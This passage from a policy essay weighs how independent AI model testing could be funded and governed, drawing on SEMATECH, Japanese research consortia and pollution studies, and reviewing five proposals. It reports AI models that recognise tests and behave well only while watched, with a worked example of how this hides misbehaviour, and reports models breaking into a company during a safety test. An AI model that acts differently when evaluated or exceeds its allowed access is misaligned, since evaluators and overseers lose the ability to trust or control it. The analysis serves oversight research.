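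Of the organisational features, a focus on basic research was most clearly linked to more patenting by members. Research managers rated how basic their consortium's work had been on a five-point scale. When a consortium was one standard deviation more basic than average, the ratio of members' patents after it began to those before was about a third higher. These ratings cover far fewer consortia, and managers gave them when the projects were finished or nearly so, so a good outcome may have affected how they remembered the work. Centralised management made no detectable difference, and bigger budgets made little, though the economists warn that they may have measured spending badly.

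Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) had earlier found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that frequent participation in consortia raised companies' research spending and productivity, partly because the companies learned from one another. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, seem to have cut their research spending.

Patents measure invention, not honesty, so a consortium of cigarette makers could have scored very well on this scale by patenting ventilated filters. The Japanese government also often brought together companies that were not direct rivals, so the data are less informative about consortia of close competitors. With those cautions, the findings favour joint work on general problems of AI measurement, such as estimating error, over joint decisions about pass marks. Leading AI developers have similar technical skills, which helped the Japanese consortia, but they also sell to many of the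 same customers, which may have hurt those consortia.

### Where AI differs

**Speed.** The Six Cities reanalysis came out three years after the EPA had set its limits, and the kidney markers took a decade to get from rats to people. An AI model may be obsolete within months. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers now had days with a new model instead of weeks. Several of them often shared one capped connection. Peña and colleagues found that partnerships run by a small executive group can change direction faster than those whose members vote, which is an argument against leaving AI test methods to a large consortium.

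Tests also become outdated quickly. Many models score so highly on routine hacking benchmarks that the scores barely distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that the company had been asked for a harder version, in which models would exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and hostile governments are among the other bidders. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or up to a fifth of CAISSI's yearly allocation, and each would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it.

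Even a quick test before release may come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing, so public release is no longer the barrier that matters. If he is right, outsiders would have to start testing much earlier, on models that developers guard even more closely.

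**Models that recognise tests.** Some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use, whereas a cigarette can't recognise a smoking machine, although its designer can. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well only while being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real situations, but recognises three out of four tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 5% of tests. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise the kind of situation without having seen the question before.

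Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says developers refuse such access because it could expose trade secrets, and proposes secure hardware that would let a tester take approved measurements inside a model without seeing its raw parameters. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers also have secrets to protect, because a held-back test loses its value once the developer sees it.

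**Control of access.** *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing group METR, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". SEMATECH's chipmakers could switch suppliers, but an evaluator who offends one of the few leading developers can't find a substitute for that developer's models.

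Governments have more leverage. In May 2026 the US government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web counted more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, some of them on unreleased models. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that officials have much more reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer than whether it favours the officials themselves.

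Evaluators with no ties to developers or government can still lack public trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thinks critics should judge evaluators by their decisions rather than their acquaintances, and worries more that some evaluators fear losing access if they speak out. The distinction is fair, but a group that wants to persuade its opponents may still need some of those opponents on its board, much as the Health Effects Institute needed directors acceptable to both the EPA and the carmakers.

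**Results that can delay a product.** Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, and by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Carmakers also faced findings that could cost them money, but a tighter pollution limit affected the whole industry and took effect over years. An AI test could hold up one company for a month while its rivals kept selling. If a new model would earn a hypothetical $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $600 million, more than six times the roughly $90 million that CAISI and UK AISI together spend in a year.

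Removing the consequences would ease the pressure on testers, but it would also remove much of the reason for testing. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review with no consequence is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies under review is not independent. The kidney consortium, which mostly used compounds with known effects, suggests a way to partly avoid this tradeoff. AI testers could settle a method and its pass mark on models already on sale, before anyone knows how the next one will score. They would still have to revise the method when models outgrew it, and developers would try to influence each revision.

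AI is easier to measure in one respect. Several laboratories can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, whereas the Six Cities researchers had to follow people for at least 14 years. Another laboratory can therefore check a disputed AI result in days, if the developer allows it.

### Five proposals

Recent proposals concentrate on who should pay testers and who should choose them, but settling those questions won't fix a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The same group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as a warning. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

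#### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, run an opt-in system of industry fees and assign an auditor to each job. The best argument for it is that companies now either test their own models or choose the outside testers.

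Who chooses the auditor can greatly change a model's chance of passing. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 60% chance of failing a borderline model, and the developer can learn in advance what each would conclude. If the developer chooses, the model has a 92% chance of passing, because it fails only if all five auditors would fail it. If the clearinghouse assigns an auditor at random, the chance is 40%.

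The strongest objection is that participation is opt-in. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and the companies that join can threaten to leave. Compulsory fees would fix this but would need a tougher law. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government's restraint. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have eroded federal agencies' independence. But the agency would still decide who counted as an auditor. Wallsten regards new government bodies as politically fragile and cites the US AI Safety Institute, which lost its original mission within about 18 months. He also cites UK AISI because it changed its name, though its funding has since grown.

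#### A pooled fund for assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. After a set period, each assessor would have to switch to assessing a different company.

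Their best argument for paying assessors from a pool comes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. An assessor paid from a pool has less to fear from displeasing any one company.

But the pool does not counter an interest that all the companies share. Every cigarette maker benefited from a machine that left the filter holes open, and every AI developer might benefit from a hacking test that allows only one attempt. Wallsten argues that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus because they depend on the goodwill of the organisations they study. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

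Koivula and Tlaie take the TÜV as their model. These German technical inspection organisations grew out of an association that entrepreneurs founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. The association also insured boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money. But the pooled fund would lose nothing directly if an assessor missed a danger. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers and liability laws will eventually create that financial pressure. Until then, the fund would be more like the Health Effects Institute if it received public money comparable to the industry's and the public had a say in choosing its board.

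#### The AI Safety Fund

A small industry-backed fund already exists. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports more than $10 million in funding since October 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund has made two rounds of grants for independent research, and its aims include standard evaluations by third parties. The best argument for it is that it needed no new law and has already paid outside researchers.

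The fund's main weakness is that the industry now runs it. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly since then. A month after Meridian's announcement, Koivula and Tlaie still cited its role as a precedent for their own plan. The forum may choose projects fairly, but its member companies have an interest in which questions researchers ask. The fund is also small, with a total of about what the pooled fund would collect from its smallest contributor, and the forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects.

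#### AVERI

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It develops standards for audits and argues for their use but doesn't audit anyone, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. At the launch, Brundage and others published a framework with four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's limited outside testing, and the highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty.

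Brundage's most persuasive argument is that customers, insurers and investors could demand audits without waiting for a government. All three can lose money if an audit is wrong, so they are in much the same position as SEMATECH's chipmakers. AVERI also has at least eight donors, so no single donor should be able to dictate its standards.

AVERI can't force a developer to admit an auditor, and the groups that might force one to do so care mainly about their own losses. An insurer, for example, may insist on tests for faults that interrupt a client's business but pay less attention to disasters too large for any policy to cover. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes its own standards, so it has a commercial interest in what auditors check. Kahn also reports a shortage of qualified auditors.

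#### A "SEMATECH for AI"

In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues for an AI consortium with a narrow purpose and private capital that would close when its work was done. It would pay for precompetitive research that the market neglects, including new ways to test what models can do.

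The best argument for having companies fund the research is that they will notice if their money is producing useless work. Frazier cites Intel, which reported that its $17 million in contributions saved it $300 million. The Japanese evidence also supports limiting a consortium to basic research, and a closing date would prevent it from continuing after its members lost interest.

The strongest objection is that AI developers would be selling the products under test, whereas SEMATECH's members bought the products it tested. A closing date also suits some kinds of work better than others. Members could finish a common format for reporting results and disband, but someone has to keep replacing benchmarks of hacking ability as models master them. Frazier also wants the consortium to help the United States keep pace with its rivals, which would make it awkward to publish unfavorable results for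 American models.
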